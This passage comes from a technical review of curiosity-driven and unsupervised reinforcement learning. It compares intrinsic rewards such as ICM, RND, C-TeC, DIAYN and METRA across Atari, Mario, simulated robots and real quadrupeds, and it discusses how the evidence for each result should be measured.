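| ProtoRL | States far from a balanced set of remembered ones | It evens out | The same, plus prototypes |
| Never Give Up | States new to the episode, especially if rare overall | Partly | RND, an inverse model and a short-term memory |
| Empowerment | Positions with many distinct outcomes in reach | No | A difficult maximisation, usually approximated |
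| DIAYN | States that reveal the active skill | No, it grows | A discriminator |
| METRA | Travelling far in the skill's direction | No | A feature network with a distance limit |

### Why a changing reward is hard to optimise

Unlike a game's scoring rules, which stay fixed throughout training, a curiosity reward changes because of what the agent does. The policy is rewarded for finding prediction errors, which the model then learns to reduce.

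The declining reward affects the value function most. Suppose a new room gives a reward of 1 per step for 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, entering it is worth about 18. After many visits, the reward has dropped to 0.1 per step and the true value to 1.8, but the value network changes gradually and may still give an estimate near 18. Bootstrapping has also propagated the old estimate to the corridor outside and the rooms before it. The agent keeps returning to the room until all these estimates have fallen.

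Stored rewards also go out of date. Many algorithms train repeatedly on old transitions, but a reward computed on the first visit to a state is wrong by the hundredth visit. APT therefore recomputes the reward each time it draws a transition from memory.

Training also does not settle on a final policy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues' agents scored best when they interacted with certain objects, but once the interactions became repetitive, the agents had no reason to continue and the score fell. The behaviour of the finished agent therefore depends partly on when training stops.

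Some of this change is unavoidable, because a curiosity reward shrinks as the forward model learns. But if φ is also learning, the forward model's target moves, and the reward for a familiar state can change even though the agent has discovered nothing new. Researchers can avoid this second kind of change through their choice of features.

### Which features to predict

In the 54-environment study, Burda and colleagues set three criteria for the features φ. The features should be compact, with few numbers and no irrelevant detail. They should be sufficient, keeping everything important, since an agent cannot earn reward for exploring something its features omit. And they should be stable, meaning they don't change during training. None of the four options compared in the study clearly meets all three criteria.

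| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed random network | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No |

Raw pixels lose no information, but irrelevant detail can dominate the prediction error. An 84 × 84 image has 7,056 pixels. If half of them are background that flickers unpredictably by a tenth of full brightness, the squared error is about 35. If the model predicts an eight-pixel ball in the wrong place, 16 pixels are wrong by full brightness, so the squared error is only 16 and the agent gets more reward from the flicker than from the ball.

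A fixed random network is the same kind of network, but its random initial weights are never trained. Its output is a scrambled summary of the image that may not preserve what matters. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short code from which it can approximately reconstruct the original, so the code keeps most of the image's content, including noise.

Inverse-dynamics features, which ICM uses, filter out noise better but can leave out too much. In the paddle game, the paddle's positions before and after a move are enough to work out which move the agent made, so the features don't have to include the ball, at least until it reaches the paddle. Pathak and colleagues wanted features to include things that affect the agent but that it can't control, but predicting actions does not guarantee this.

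Training the features in advance and then freezing them would make them stable. But this needs images from the whole game, and an agent acting at random collects images only from near the start.

Burda and colleagues compared all four by game score on eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.* Pixels did badly everywhere. The autoencoder did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and was somewhat unstable, so they dropped it from later experiments. Across all 48 Atari games, inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in 55%, or about 26 games to 22, which is close to a tie given three runs per setting.

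Untrained features do surprisingly well. Burda and colleagues suggest that Atari images are simple enough for a random network to preserve the important information, and that a fixed target is easier for the forward model to learn. They expected learned features to matter more in visually complex environments. Results from *Super Mario Bros.* tentatively support this, since inverse-dynamics features, but not random ones, helped on a new level with a night-time colour scheme.

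### The 2018 training recipe

Most of Burda and colleagues' other choices were meant to limit the effects of a changing reward. For the learning algorithm they used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. They chose it because it is robust and needs little tuning. It also discards each batch of experience after a few passes, so it avoids training on old rewards. One round of training on an Atari game works like this:

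1. Before the first round, run an agent that acts at random for 10,000 steps and record the mean and standard deviation of the observations. Use these to normalise every observation from then on. Otherwise the features may hardly vary from one image to the next, and a frozen random network cannot adjust to correct this.
2. Run 128 copies of the game in parallel for 128 steps each, which gives 16,384 transitions. Experience from many copies is more varied, and Burda and colleagues found that adding copies made training much more stable.
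3. Compute the prediction error for each transition and divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted sum of rewards. This keeps the value function's targets on a similar scale as the errors shrink.
4. Compute the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than the value function expected. Bootstrap through every reset, with no episode end. Then rescale the advantages in the batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the policy updates stay a similar size.
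5. Make three passes over the batch, training the networks with a learning rate of 0.0001, and start again.

The images are greyscale, the networks receive the last four frames, and each action repeats for four frames. For the 3D mazes and simulated robots, the researchers could run only 32 copies of the environment in parallel. In *Super Mario Bros.* they also tried 2,048, and the agent explored much more of the game in the same number of updates. Each update used 16 times as much experience, so the result shows that larger batches help, not that the agent learned more from each frame.

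When the reward is divided by a running estimate of its own spread, the same small error produces a larger reward as that estimate falls. An agent that has learned nearly everything can then receive sizeable rewards for whatever errors remain, including errors that more learning cannot remove. The raw prediction error is therefore worth logging alongside the normalised reward, since only the raw error shows whether there is anything left to learn.

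### Choosing a reward

The choice of intrinsic reward depends first on what the agent should have at the end of pretraining. A prediction or coverage reward yields varied experience, which is useful for training a world model, but it trains only one policy, which keeps changing. DIAYN and METRA train a set of behaviours to choose from later.

If the agent can trigger randomness in the environment, plain forward error is risky, and disagreement or RND is safer. Skill methods need extra caution when the agent learns from images. In Keller and colleagues' comparison, the control family fell well behind the other two in this setting. They did not test METRA, which Park and colleagues designed partly for learning from images and used to learn varied ways of moving from pixels.

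The same comparison gives some reason to start with a simple intrinsic reward. Keller and colleagues measured how much pretraining improved an agent's return after a fixed amount of practice on a task, and expressed the gain as a percentage of the return of an agent trained on that task.

| Reward | Average gain from pretraining |
|---|---|
| ProtoRL | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up | 23.8% |
| RND | 20.1% |
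| Disagreement | 19.8% |
| Forward error in the world model's own features | 17.7% |
| ICM | 12.8% |
| A variant of APT | −1.7% |

Forward error beat ICM without any special features, probably because the world model had already learned good ones. Two more elaborate versions of disagreement did no better than the original. The added components in Never Give Up and ProtoRL seemed to help, but the gap between ProtoRL and APT is hard to interpret because the APT variant trained its features to increase novelty instead of using contrastive learning.

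These averages cover nine settings but only two environments, a simulated walker and Craftax, and all the agents used Dreamer instead of PPO. A difference of a few points is therefore a weak reason to choose one method over another. The ranking also changed with the environment. Many coverage and control rewards that beat random actions on the DeepMind Control Suite did no better than random actions in Craftax, so any new environment needs its own comparison with a random agent.

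## What curious agents learned in games and simple physics

Burda and colleagues ran their method in 54 environments to see what behaviour curiosity alone would produce. The curiosity reward is a poor measure of that behaviour because it falls as the agent's predictions improve. They instead used the game score in Atari and *Super Mario Bros.*, episode length in two-player Pong and the number of bounces in juggling. For the walking robot, they had only video.

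### Atari games without the score

Burda and colleagues first looked at eight Atari games, averaging three runs for each. Most of the score curves rose during training. In some games the curious agents did about as well as agents trained on the score.

In Breakout, a curious agent can score points as a by-product of seeking unfamiliar patterns of bricks. Each time the ball knocks out a brick, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and less familiar, so the forward model makes larger errors and the agent earns more curiosity reward. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which earns the agent less curiosity reward because it has seen that wall so often. The agent therefore learns to keep the ball in play.

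Burda and colleagues then compared curious agents with an agent that acted at random in 48 games. According to the main text, the curious agent collected more points in 75% of the games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. The figures in an appendix are lower, at 71% and 67%, a difference of about two games in each case. For the appendix, they counted games in which the curious agent was ahead for most of training, but they don't specify in the main text when they made the comparison. If they made it at the end of training, they would also have counted games in which the curious agent overtook the random one late, which could explain the higher figures.

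Even the lowest figure is unlikely to be luck. If each game were a coin toss, the curious agent would win 32 or more of the 48 less than 2% of the time. But these percentages ignore the size of each win, so barely beating random button-pressing counts as much as scoring ten times as many points.

In the remaining games, the curious agents scored about the same as the random agent or worse. Burda and colleagues write that in some of them, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agent even seemed to minimise the score. They suggest that the score may have little to do with what the agent explores, or that the agent may explore badly, but they don't work out which reason applies to which game. Doing so would take a separate measure of exploration, since an agent could score badly whether it sees many new situations or none.

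### Later runs on Atari

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, a study of several agents, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) ran the released 2018 curiosity code on three Atari games. They used "sticky actions", which means that 25% of the time the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new choice. This makes the games less predictable and keeps agents from relying on a memorised sequence of button presses. The table gives the average game reward per step over 100 million frames of training.

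| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 |
| ICM, no game score | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.0000 |
| RND, no game score | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
| PPO trained on the game score | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 |
| ICM plus the game score | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.062 |

The Breakout result held up well. ICM scored almost ten times as much as random play, and both curious agents outscored the PPO agent that trained on the score. The comparison with PPO is less striking than it looks because the PPO agent came from a different code library and the averages include early training. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and rescues divers, ICM beat random play by only 16% and RND scored slightly below it. ICM without the score earned no points in Montezuma's Revenge.

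*Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration* (2021) found similarly mixed results when it tested a reward for learning about the environment's dynamics in 18 Atari games. Agents trained with this reward scored higher than those trained with ICM, disagreement and one other method in 15 of the games, but they scored about the same as a random agent in Solaris, Centipede and Time Pilot. The paper includes random scores because beating other curiosity methods doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything.

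In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which covered 18 games with five runs each, sticky actions also made most of the established methods score much lower. Disagreement's scores fell less, as expected for a reward that fades when outcomes are random. The 2018 Atari percentages may therefore depend partly on how predictable the standard games are.

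### Rallying in Pong

In ordinary Atari Pong, the agent plays against a fixed computer opponent. Burda and colleagues found that the curious agent's episodes kept getting longer while its score levelled off. They concluded that it was maximising bounces rather than points. This makes sense for a curious agent, because winning or losing a point ends the rally and leads to another familiar serve.

This skill may depend partly on having a fixed opponent competent enough to return the ball. Burda and colleagues therefore had a curiosity-driven agent control both paddles. The two players shared the early layers of one network, and each action was a pair of moves, one for each paddle. Because the agent played both sides, the score no longer measured its skill, so they measured episode length instead.

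The Pong episodes grew longer until they reached a limit of the emulator. After a certain number of steps, it began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions. Episode length jumped suddenly at that point, and a reader who saw only the curve could mistake the jump for a breakthrough in learning.

Episode length is an indirect measure of rallying. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so it lasts between 21 and 41 points depending on how close it is. A closer score could therefore nearly double the length of an episode even if the rallies didn't improve, but it could not on its own make a game long enough to break the emulator.

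*Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration* repeated the experiment with a different prediction-based reward. Episodes reached 10,000 steps, which is more than 240 steps per point even in the closest possible game, and the emulator broke in the same way. A version of the 2018 method with random features reached the same result but needed twice as many training steps. The rallying result has therefore been reproduced, though with a closely related method.

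The same paper describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing its strategy alone. Long rallies don't establish this. The behaviour is closer to cooperation than to competition, because two curious agents both benefit from keeping the ball in play, whereas a player trying to win at Pong should hit it where the other cannot reach it.

It is less clear why a rally stays interesting than why a reset is dull. One likely reason is that the ball's path depends on exactly where and how the paddle hits it, so a small error in the forward model's estimate of the hit leads to a large error in predicting where the ball will go. *Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration* gives a similar explanation for Atari Tennis, where its own method did relatively poorly. In that game, prediction error rises when the ball moves faster or the agent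 hits it in an awkward direction, so a reward for prediction error favours good shots.

### Juggling and walking

The two robot tasks came from Roboschool, a physics simulator in which movement is harder to control than in an Atari game. The juggling task had one paddle, two balls and 25 possible actions, and the agent received only images. Burda and colleagues counted how often the balls bounced, as a rough measure of how much the agent interacted with them. The agent learned to intercept and hit the balls when they came into its area.

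"Juggling" overstates what was measured, because a bounce count doesn't show whether the agent is keeping two balls up in a controlled way or just hitting whichever ball comes near. The count also needs a comparison with a randomly moving paddle, which would hit some balls too.

The Ant is a simulated four-legged robot with eight controllable joints. Its usual reward is the distance it covers along a track, but a curious agent is not rewarded for following the track and may walk off in any direction. Burda and colleagues therefore did not evaluate the agent by distance along the track. They reported that "a walking like behavior emerges" and referred readers to a video. They published recordings from all 54 environments, so readers can watch the Ant, but a recording cannot show how often it walks or how its movement compares with random twitching of the joints.

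In *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021) give better evidence that a curious Ant can get around. They put an Ant in a maze, divided the maze into seven sections and counted how many it reached. Agents trained with ICM, disagreement or the paper's own reward reached the end in all eight runs, within 150,000 steps. Random agents stalled well short of it. The task was easier than the 2018 version because it used a short list of measurements instead of images. Reaching the end of the maze also doesn't show that the Ant has a regular gait.

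### Eleven levels of Mario

The 2017 curiosity agent had crossed about a third of Mario's first level before a pit stopped it. With PPO, a faster simulator and about 100 times as much training, Burda and colleagues' agents passed several levels. With 2,048 parallel copies of the game instead of 128, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The larger batches also led to higher final scores, so they did more than speed up the early stages. (The researchers separately tested whether practice on one level helped on another.)

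Mario suits a curious agent unusually well because moving right constantly brings new scenery and enemies into view, and is also how the player finishes a level. *marai agent* (2019), an independent replication, reports that curiosity encouraged the agent to move right or find bonus rooms, which was often enough to complete a level. The agent trained for up to 350 hours of game time on each level. The videos show its furthest progress on a selection of levels, so they show what the method can achieve but not how reliably.

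Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) checked earlier results more systematically with *RLeXplore*, a software library that implements eight intrinsic rewards on top of PPO. They trained agents on Mario without the game's reward, with ten runs per setting and 10 million steps per run. Their version of ICM reached 30%, the same figure they list for the original method. They describe it as the share of episodes that solved the task, but the 2017 agent's 30% was the share of the first level it crossed, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Their version of RIDE, which rewards actions that greatly change the agent's learned features, more than doubled the method's earlier result of 23%.

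These results depended heavily on details unrelated to the idea of curiosity. RND scored zero in Mario unless the researchers normalised its observations using a running mean and standard deviation. With almost all the methods, agents failed to explore when the reward wasn't scaled. Rescaling rewards between their minimum and maximum values worked more reliably for most methods than the usual approach of dividing by a running standard deviation. A replication could therefore fail because it lacks a normalisation step, or succeed partly because researchers chose its settings by looking at the game score.

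The experiments also differ from the 2018 study in how they treat episode endings. Yuan and colleagues kept the standard training loop, in which the environment returns a terminal signal. Unless their settings removed that signal, their agents could have learned from a survival bonus as well as from curiosity. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that agents can finish Mario levels without a task reward than that agents need no episode-end signal.

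### How to measure behaviour nobody asked for

An agent with no task can do almost anything, and an observer who watches enough recordings will probably find something that resembles a skill. The best protection against this is to choose the measure before training. Mazzaglia and colleagues did so in two other physics tasks: Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Half-Cheetah, which simulates a two-legged runner. They divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited.

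| Reward | Mountain Car, bins visited | Half-Cheetah, bins visited |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 92% | 73% |
| ICM | 92% | 60% |
| Disagreement | 91% | 60% |
| RND | 67% | 26% |
| Random actions | 15% | 17% |

Latent Bayesian surprise, the paper's own method, rewards the agent when a new observation changes its beliefs about a hidden variable in its model. The random agent gives a baseline for the other scores in the table. RND's 26% in Half-Cheetah, for example, is only 9 points above the 17% that random actions achieve. The random score also differs between environments, so percentages from different tasks cannot be compared directly.

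Coverage is also a limited measure, because an agent may reach a bin once without being able to reach it again on request. The behaviour it rewards depends on how the bins are defined. Bins based on a robot's position reward travelling, while bins based on its joint angles reward trying out many poses, including useless ones.

The number of runs matters because deep reinforcement learning often gives different results from different random starting weights. If three runs score 10, 10 and 100, their average is 40, although no run scored near 40 and two learned very little. Burda and colleagues generally used three runs, Mazzaglia and colleagues used eight for the physics tasks, and Yuan and colleagues used ten. Individual results or a spread are more informative than an average alone, and the best result of several runs should be labelled as such. In their Atari comparison, Mazzaglia and colleagues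 also reused the published 2018 curves as baselines, so it is not an independent test of the 2018 method.

Video and numbers are most useful together. Recordings would reveal whether an agent had raised its bounce count by trapping a ball against a wall, or whether an emulator had stopped working. Numbers show whether the recorded behaviour is typical. A few simple additions would have made the claims about the 2018 environments easier to judge.

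| Environment | Measure in 2018 | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Game score, with a random agent | How many different situations the agent reached |
| Two-player Pong | Episode length | Paddle hits per point |
| Juggling | Number of bounces | Bounces from a randomly moving paddle |
| Ant | Video | Distance from the start in any direction |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | Score and levels discovered | Levels reached in each run |

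### Does curious behaviour resemble human play?

Matusch and colleagues asked whether researchers could evaluate agents without using the game's score. They collected over 2 billion steps of experience from seven kinds of agent, including one that did nothing. All seven played Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and five also played a Minecraft task about chopping wood. They computed several measures from the stored experience, without training a new agent for each one.

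To make this manageable, they shrank every frame to 8 × 8 pixels with four brightness levels and treated frames that became identical as the same situation. They then computed input entropy, a measure of coverage, empowerment, a measure of control, and information gain, a measure of how much the agent's experience revealed about which situations can follow which actions.

To compare the agents with people, they used recordings of human play and divided the number of situations that both the agent and the humans had seen by the number that either had seen. If the humans saw 60 situations and the agent saw 100, with 20 in both sets, the similarity would be 20/140, or 0.14. They then calculated correlations between measures across the 26 combinations of agent and environment. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

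| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Task reward had a correlation of 0.67 with human similarity. Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic measures may be more useful than typical task rewards for designing agents that behave like human players.

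Input entropy also helps show whether a low score is due to poor exploration or to a game that doesn't reward what the agent finds. In Seaquest, RND scored below the random agent, but its input entropy was 17.0 against 12.4, equivalent to spreading its time evenly over almost 100 times as many situations. The agent was exploring, but the score didn't reward what it found. In Montezuma's Revenge, ICM's entropy was only slightly above the random agent's, 7.9 against 7.2, which is equivalent to about twice as many situations. Poor exploration is a more plausible explanation there.

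The correlations call for some caution. Four of the 26 combinations involve the agent that did nothing. It came last on nearly every measure, which probably made them look more closely related than they are. The human recordings contained about 250,000 frames per Atari game, compared with 100 million for each agent, and Matusch and colleagues did not know what instructions the players had received. Some link between entropy and this kind of similarity is also to be expected, because an agent that sees more situations has more chances to see the ones that humans saw.

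The definition of information gain made an even bigger difference. The version in the table counts each distinct transition once. When Matusch and colleagues counted every repetition instead, the correlation with task reward fell from 0.49 to −0.44, and the correlation with human similarity fell from 0.79 to −0.36. They argue that counting once makes more sense in these nearly deterministic games, where seeing a transition again teaches the agent little. Two other formulas, based on the logarithm and the square root of the counts, also gave positive correlations. Still, a researcher who chose among these versions after seeing the results could support opposite conclusions.

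*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents more directly in Crafter, a small game similar to Minecraft. Adults and children played for up to 20 minutes without seeing a score or being told the goal. The agents trained for a million steps, with 13 agents for each reward. The study used several fixed measures of exploration, including how much of the map a player visited and how many of the game's achievements they unlocked, such as making a tool.

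Adults beat the curious agents on every measure, though they already knew about trees, tools and food. People who unlocked more achievements also had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions in Crafter have no effect. Entropy rose quickly then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so entropy may be a better guide early in exploration and empowerment a better one later.

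One of their agents trained on APT, the coverage reward based on distances between states. It ended with lower entropy than the other trained agents, including one trained only on the game's achievements. An agent trained on an intrinsic reward therefore may not behave as the reward's name suggests, even when its behaviour is measured by the quantity the reward is supposed to increase.

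## What robot and open-world agents learned, and why behaviours disappear

A curious agent usually ends its training with a single policy, which shows only what the agent was doing when training stopped. In 2021, Groth and colleagues at DeepMind trained two simulated robots on prediction error alone, for 100,000 episodes each, and saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes to keep a record of earlier behaviour. Both robots learned potentially useful skills and then moved on to other behaviour.

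### A robot arm and a humanoid over 100,000 episodes

One robot was a JACO arm with a gripper, nine controllable joints in all, working over a bin that held a red cube and a blue cube. The other was OP3, a humanoid with 20 joints. The agents received lists of measurements instead of images, and a forward model f predicted the next list. The reward was the squared error, passed through a function that keeps it below 1:

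r = tanh(10 × (f(s, a) − s′)²)

The arm soon began pushing both cubes around. It then learned that a cube was easier to pick up after being pushed up the bin's sloping wall. At about 15,000 episodes it began to favour the red cube and to hold it in the air, and by about 25,000 it could pick up a cube without using the slope. From around 40,000 it carried cubes out of the work area and put them down far away. At 70,000 it was balancing cubes on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it started trying to move both at once.

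The humanoid spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. It then stumbled forwards and backwards, hardly lifting its feet, until about episode 30,000, when it started swinging its arms and taking bigger steps. Near episode 40,000 it balanced on one foot with the other leg stretched out. It also learned to catch itself when falling backwards, which led to sitting down. Around episode 55,000 it went back to walking, this time with quick turns and backward leaps, and after episode 70,000 it returned to balancing, now adding knee bends.

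Groth and colleagues write that behaviours like these emerged consistently, but each published timeline comes from one run. They tested each saved copy 20 times, the arm on reaching and lifting and the humanoid on walking, using scores the agents never received. These tests confirm that the arm lifted and the humanoid walked in those runs. The evidence for sitting, leaping and balancing cubes comes from people watching video.

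The setup also encouraged some of this behaviour. Of the arm's 72 measurements, 48 describe the cubes, so a moving cube can cause the forward model to mispredict many measurements at once. The 15-degree tilt limit on the humanoid's episodes helped teach it to balance, but also ruled out crawling or lying down. Sitting was still possible because a robot can sit with its hips upright.

### Why a behaviour disappears

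Suppose lifting a cube at first gives a squared error of 0.1, and so a reward of tanh(1) = 0.76 per step. After thousands of lifts, the error has dropped to 0.005 and the reward to 0.05. Carrying a cube out of the bin still gives an error of 0.05 and a reward of 0.46, so the policy shifts towards carrying. The agent gets no reward for remaining able to lift. The same network weights produce every movement, so updates that improve one behaviour can damage another, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

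An agent that no longer lifts cubes may have lost the ability or only the incentive. Testing the saved copies cannot distinguish these, because each copy has only one behaviour to test. To find out, a researcher would have to reward a copy saved after the lifting stopped and measure how quickly the behaviour returned.

The forward model can forget as well. In SelMo, Groth and colleagues' system, the model trains on a memory of 2.5 million steps, about 12,500 full-length humanoid episodes, in which new experience replaces randomly chosen old experience. By episode 70,000, little of the one-footed balancing from episode 40,000 would have remained in this memory. If the model had become worse at predicting balancing, balancing would have started to earn reward again, which might be why the humanoid returned to it. Groth and colleagues did not test this idea.

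### Saving copies of the policy

The researchers did test one remedy, reusing saved copies of the policy from the curiosity training. They gave the arm a new task, lifting the red cube, with a reward for success. They kept five of the saved copies fixed and added a new policy that started from random weights. A hierarchical learning method could use any of the six while collecting experience, so the fixed copies helped the arm explore and the new policy learned from the results.

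Groth and colleagues drew the five helpers at random from one of three periods: the first, second or third 10,000 episodes. For comparison, they used SAC-X, an established method, with extra hand-designed rewards for reaching and moving the red cube. Helpers from the second and third periods sped up learning considerably, and the arm learned about as well as with the hand-designed rewards. The results are averages of five runs per method.

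The gain probably did not come just from having five extra policies, since copies from the first 10,000 episodes did not give the same boost. The arm's sustained lifting lasted from about episode 20,000 to 35,000, so the late helpers had practised almost exactly what the task required. This match was partly the result of choosing a good period. About 150 of the run's 1,000 copies came from the lifting period, so five copies drawn at random would include at least one of them about 56% of the time, although later copies that carried cubes might help too.

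Groth and colleagues say that recognising which behaviours are worth keeping remains an open problem. With the scores for reaching and lifting, they could find only behaviours that somebody had already thought of. They also suggest saving old versions of the forward model, each of which would reward a different kind of behaviour, but did not try this.

### Rewarding futures that are hard to predict

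Mohamed and colleagues used a reward that does not fade as the agent learns. Their method, C-TeC, trains two networks on stored experience. One network, φ, turns a state and action into a list of numbers, and the other, ψ, does the same for a state that came later in the same episode. Training pulls the two lists together when they come from the same stretch of experience and pushes them apart when they do not. With the usual setting of 0.99, the later state is about 100 steps ahead on average. The reward is the distance between the lists:

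r = ||φ(s, a) − ψ(future state)||

For the robots, this distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' entries. If φ gives (1, 0) and ψ gives (0.8, 0.6), the reward is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If ψ gives (0, 1), the reward is 2. A large distance means that the networks rate this future as unlikely given this state and action.

Mohamed and colleagues also work out what the reward would be if the networks were perfect:

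E[r] = H(future | s, a) + E[log p(future)]

The first term is the entropy of future outcomes, which is high when many are possible. The second term is high when those outcomes are common in the agent's stored experience. Suppose the agent has spent equal time in four rooms. In a corridor equally likely to lead to any of the rooms, the expected reward is log 4 + log ¼ = 0. In a dead end that keeps it in one room, the reward is 0 + log ¼ = −1.39. The agent therefore prefers places from which it could end up almost anywhere it has been.

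This idealised reward does not favour places just because they are new. If the agent had spent only 1% of its time in the fourth room, a route certain to lead there would earn log 0.01 = −4.6, much less than staying in a familiar room. C-TeC's exploration must therefore come partly from the networks' imperfections. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the distance also grows when the networks have failed to learn how states are connected. When they replaced the two networks with a single one that scored state, action and future together, the agent explored poorly.

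C-TeC reached more distinct positions than RND, ICM, APT and random actions in all three tests, over five runs each. The positions counted were those of a simulated ant in a maze, a humanoid in a U-shaped maze, and a cube that a robot arm could move. The table below also gives C-TeC's results after shorter training, and those of an older method based on a model's prediction errors.

| What moved | C-TeC, 30 million steps | C-TeC, 50 million | C-TeC, 500 million | Older model-based method |
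|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,119 | 1,916 | 2,500 | 849 |
| Humanoid | 102 | 143 | 230 | 31 |
| Cube | 31,150 | 40,000 | 135,000 | 35,000 |

The ant made most of its discoveries in the first tenth of training, while the number of cube positions more than tripled between 50 and 500 million steps. However, the cube environment was built for putting a cube in a chosen bin, which is a different task from moving it to many positions.

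C-TeC was more evenly matched with ETD, the method most similar to it, which rewards states that are far in time from everything earlier in the episode. The two covered about the same amount in the ant maze. C-TeC did better with the humanoid, though its results varied more between runs, and ETD did better with the arm. Mohamed and colleagues gave C-TeC an advantage by trying several settings for it and keeping the best overall, while using ETD's published settings.

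In the most striking behaviour, the humanoid escaped its maze by jumping over the wall. None of the other methods that Mohamed and colleagues tried produced this behaviour. They show it in pictures from several test episodes and on video, but don't report how often it happened or in how many of the five training runs. For the humanoid, the coverage score also counted height, so a jump raised the score even before the robot landed outside.

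### Achievements in Craftax

Mohamed and colleagues trained C-TeC for a billion steps in Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights enemies. They added up the agent's success rates on the game's achievements, for which it was never rewarded. C-TeC had a higher total than RND, ICM, random actions and E3B, a method that rewards states unlike others in the same episode.

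C-TeC's success in Craftax does not show that rewarding distant futures helps, because Mohamed and colleagues chose a discount of 0.3 for sampling future states in this game, which puts nearly all the weight on the next couple of steps. The agent also received a symbolic description of its surroundings, inventory, health and hunger, so it did not have to work these out from an image. Because the reward is a distance, and so never negative, it would also have acted as a survival bonus if the learner received the episode-end signal, as standard versions of PPO do.

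A task reward still has a clear advantage in this kind of game. In Crafter, on which Craftax-Classic is based, Lidayan and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for achievements beat their curious agents on most measures of exploration. The rewarded agent did about as well as adults on the average share of achievements unlocked per episode. Lidayan and colleagues also measured the share unlocked at least once over all episodes. These measures are very different for an agent that keeps changing its behaviour, because it could make a tool once and never again.

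C-TeC does not stop agents from losing behaviours. Mohamed and colleagues analysed a much simplified version of it and found no stable point that training would easily reach, so the mix of states the agent visits should keep changing.

### One network with many skills

A skill-conditioned policy is another way to keep behaviours. The training program keeps sampling every skill, so each one still gets practice, and its reward does not fade. A person can later bring back a behaviour by choosing its input, without searching through old copies of the policy.

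The drawback is that the agent learns whichever behaviours are easiest to tell apart or most easily increase the reward. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained 100 skills on a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. When they used DIAYN's reward with a single discriminator that received all the robot's motion measurements, the reward rose fastest, but most skills held the robot still in different poses. Because the discriminator could identify a skill from a distinctive pose alone, standing still could earn close to the maximum reward of log 100 ≈ 4.6 per step.

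Cui and colleagues used three discriminators, one for speed and turning, one for the body's tilt and one for the joints, and averaged their rewards, so a skill had to be recognisable from its movement as well as its pose. They then divided each measure of speed, turning and tilt into 50 bins and calculated the share of them that the skills reached.

| Discriminator's input | Bins reached |
|---|---|
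| Speed and turning | 42.9% |
| Speed, turning and tilt | 49.6% |
| All measurements together | 22.2% |
| Three separate discriminators | 58.7% |

The test leaves out joint positions, so it doesn't measure how much the still poses differ. It does show that the new skills moved in more varied ways. The robot had no task reward, but it received penalties for collisions, bouncing, jerky actions and high torque, so its training still reflected a designer's idea of good movement.

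METRA has the opposite bias, since it favours fast movement and gives the agent no reason to vary its rhythm. Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Periodic Skill Discovery*, added a second input that sets how long each cycle of movement lasts. They trained a network to place the robot's states around a circle whose size depends on this input, and rewarded the policy for moving around the circle in steps of the right length. With the input set to 20, a simulated ant repeated its movement about every 40 steps. This reward alone does not encourage the robot to go anywhere. Combined with METRA's reward, it produced a policy with separate controls for direction and rhythm, without any task reward. The evidence for the combination consists of plotted paths and videos.

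Another method, *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026), uses the body's symmetry so that learning to walk in one direction helps the robot walk in another. The paper reports that its skills covered more ground than METRA's with less training. The comparison averages four runs for an ant that received measurements and five for a four-legged robot that received images.

### Skills on real robots

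In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained skills in simulation and moved them to a real ANYmal-D four-legged robot with no further training. They divided the robot's state into parts such as position, turning and height, and gave each part its own skill input. An operator could then make the robot walk, turn, tilt or crouch, or combine these actions, such as turning while crouching.

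They also chose a different reward for each part. On a measure of skill diversity, METRA alone scored 9.8 for position against DIAYN's 0.39, but only 0.21 for turning against DIAYN's 1.07. METRA's reward for distance suits position, which has no upper limit, while turning speed stays within a narrow range. With METRA used for position and DIAYN for turning, a second policy trained to choose skills reached 80% of its navigation goals in simulation, compared with 87% when a hand-designed walking controller replaced the skills. Success varied widely between runs in both cases.

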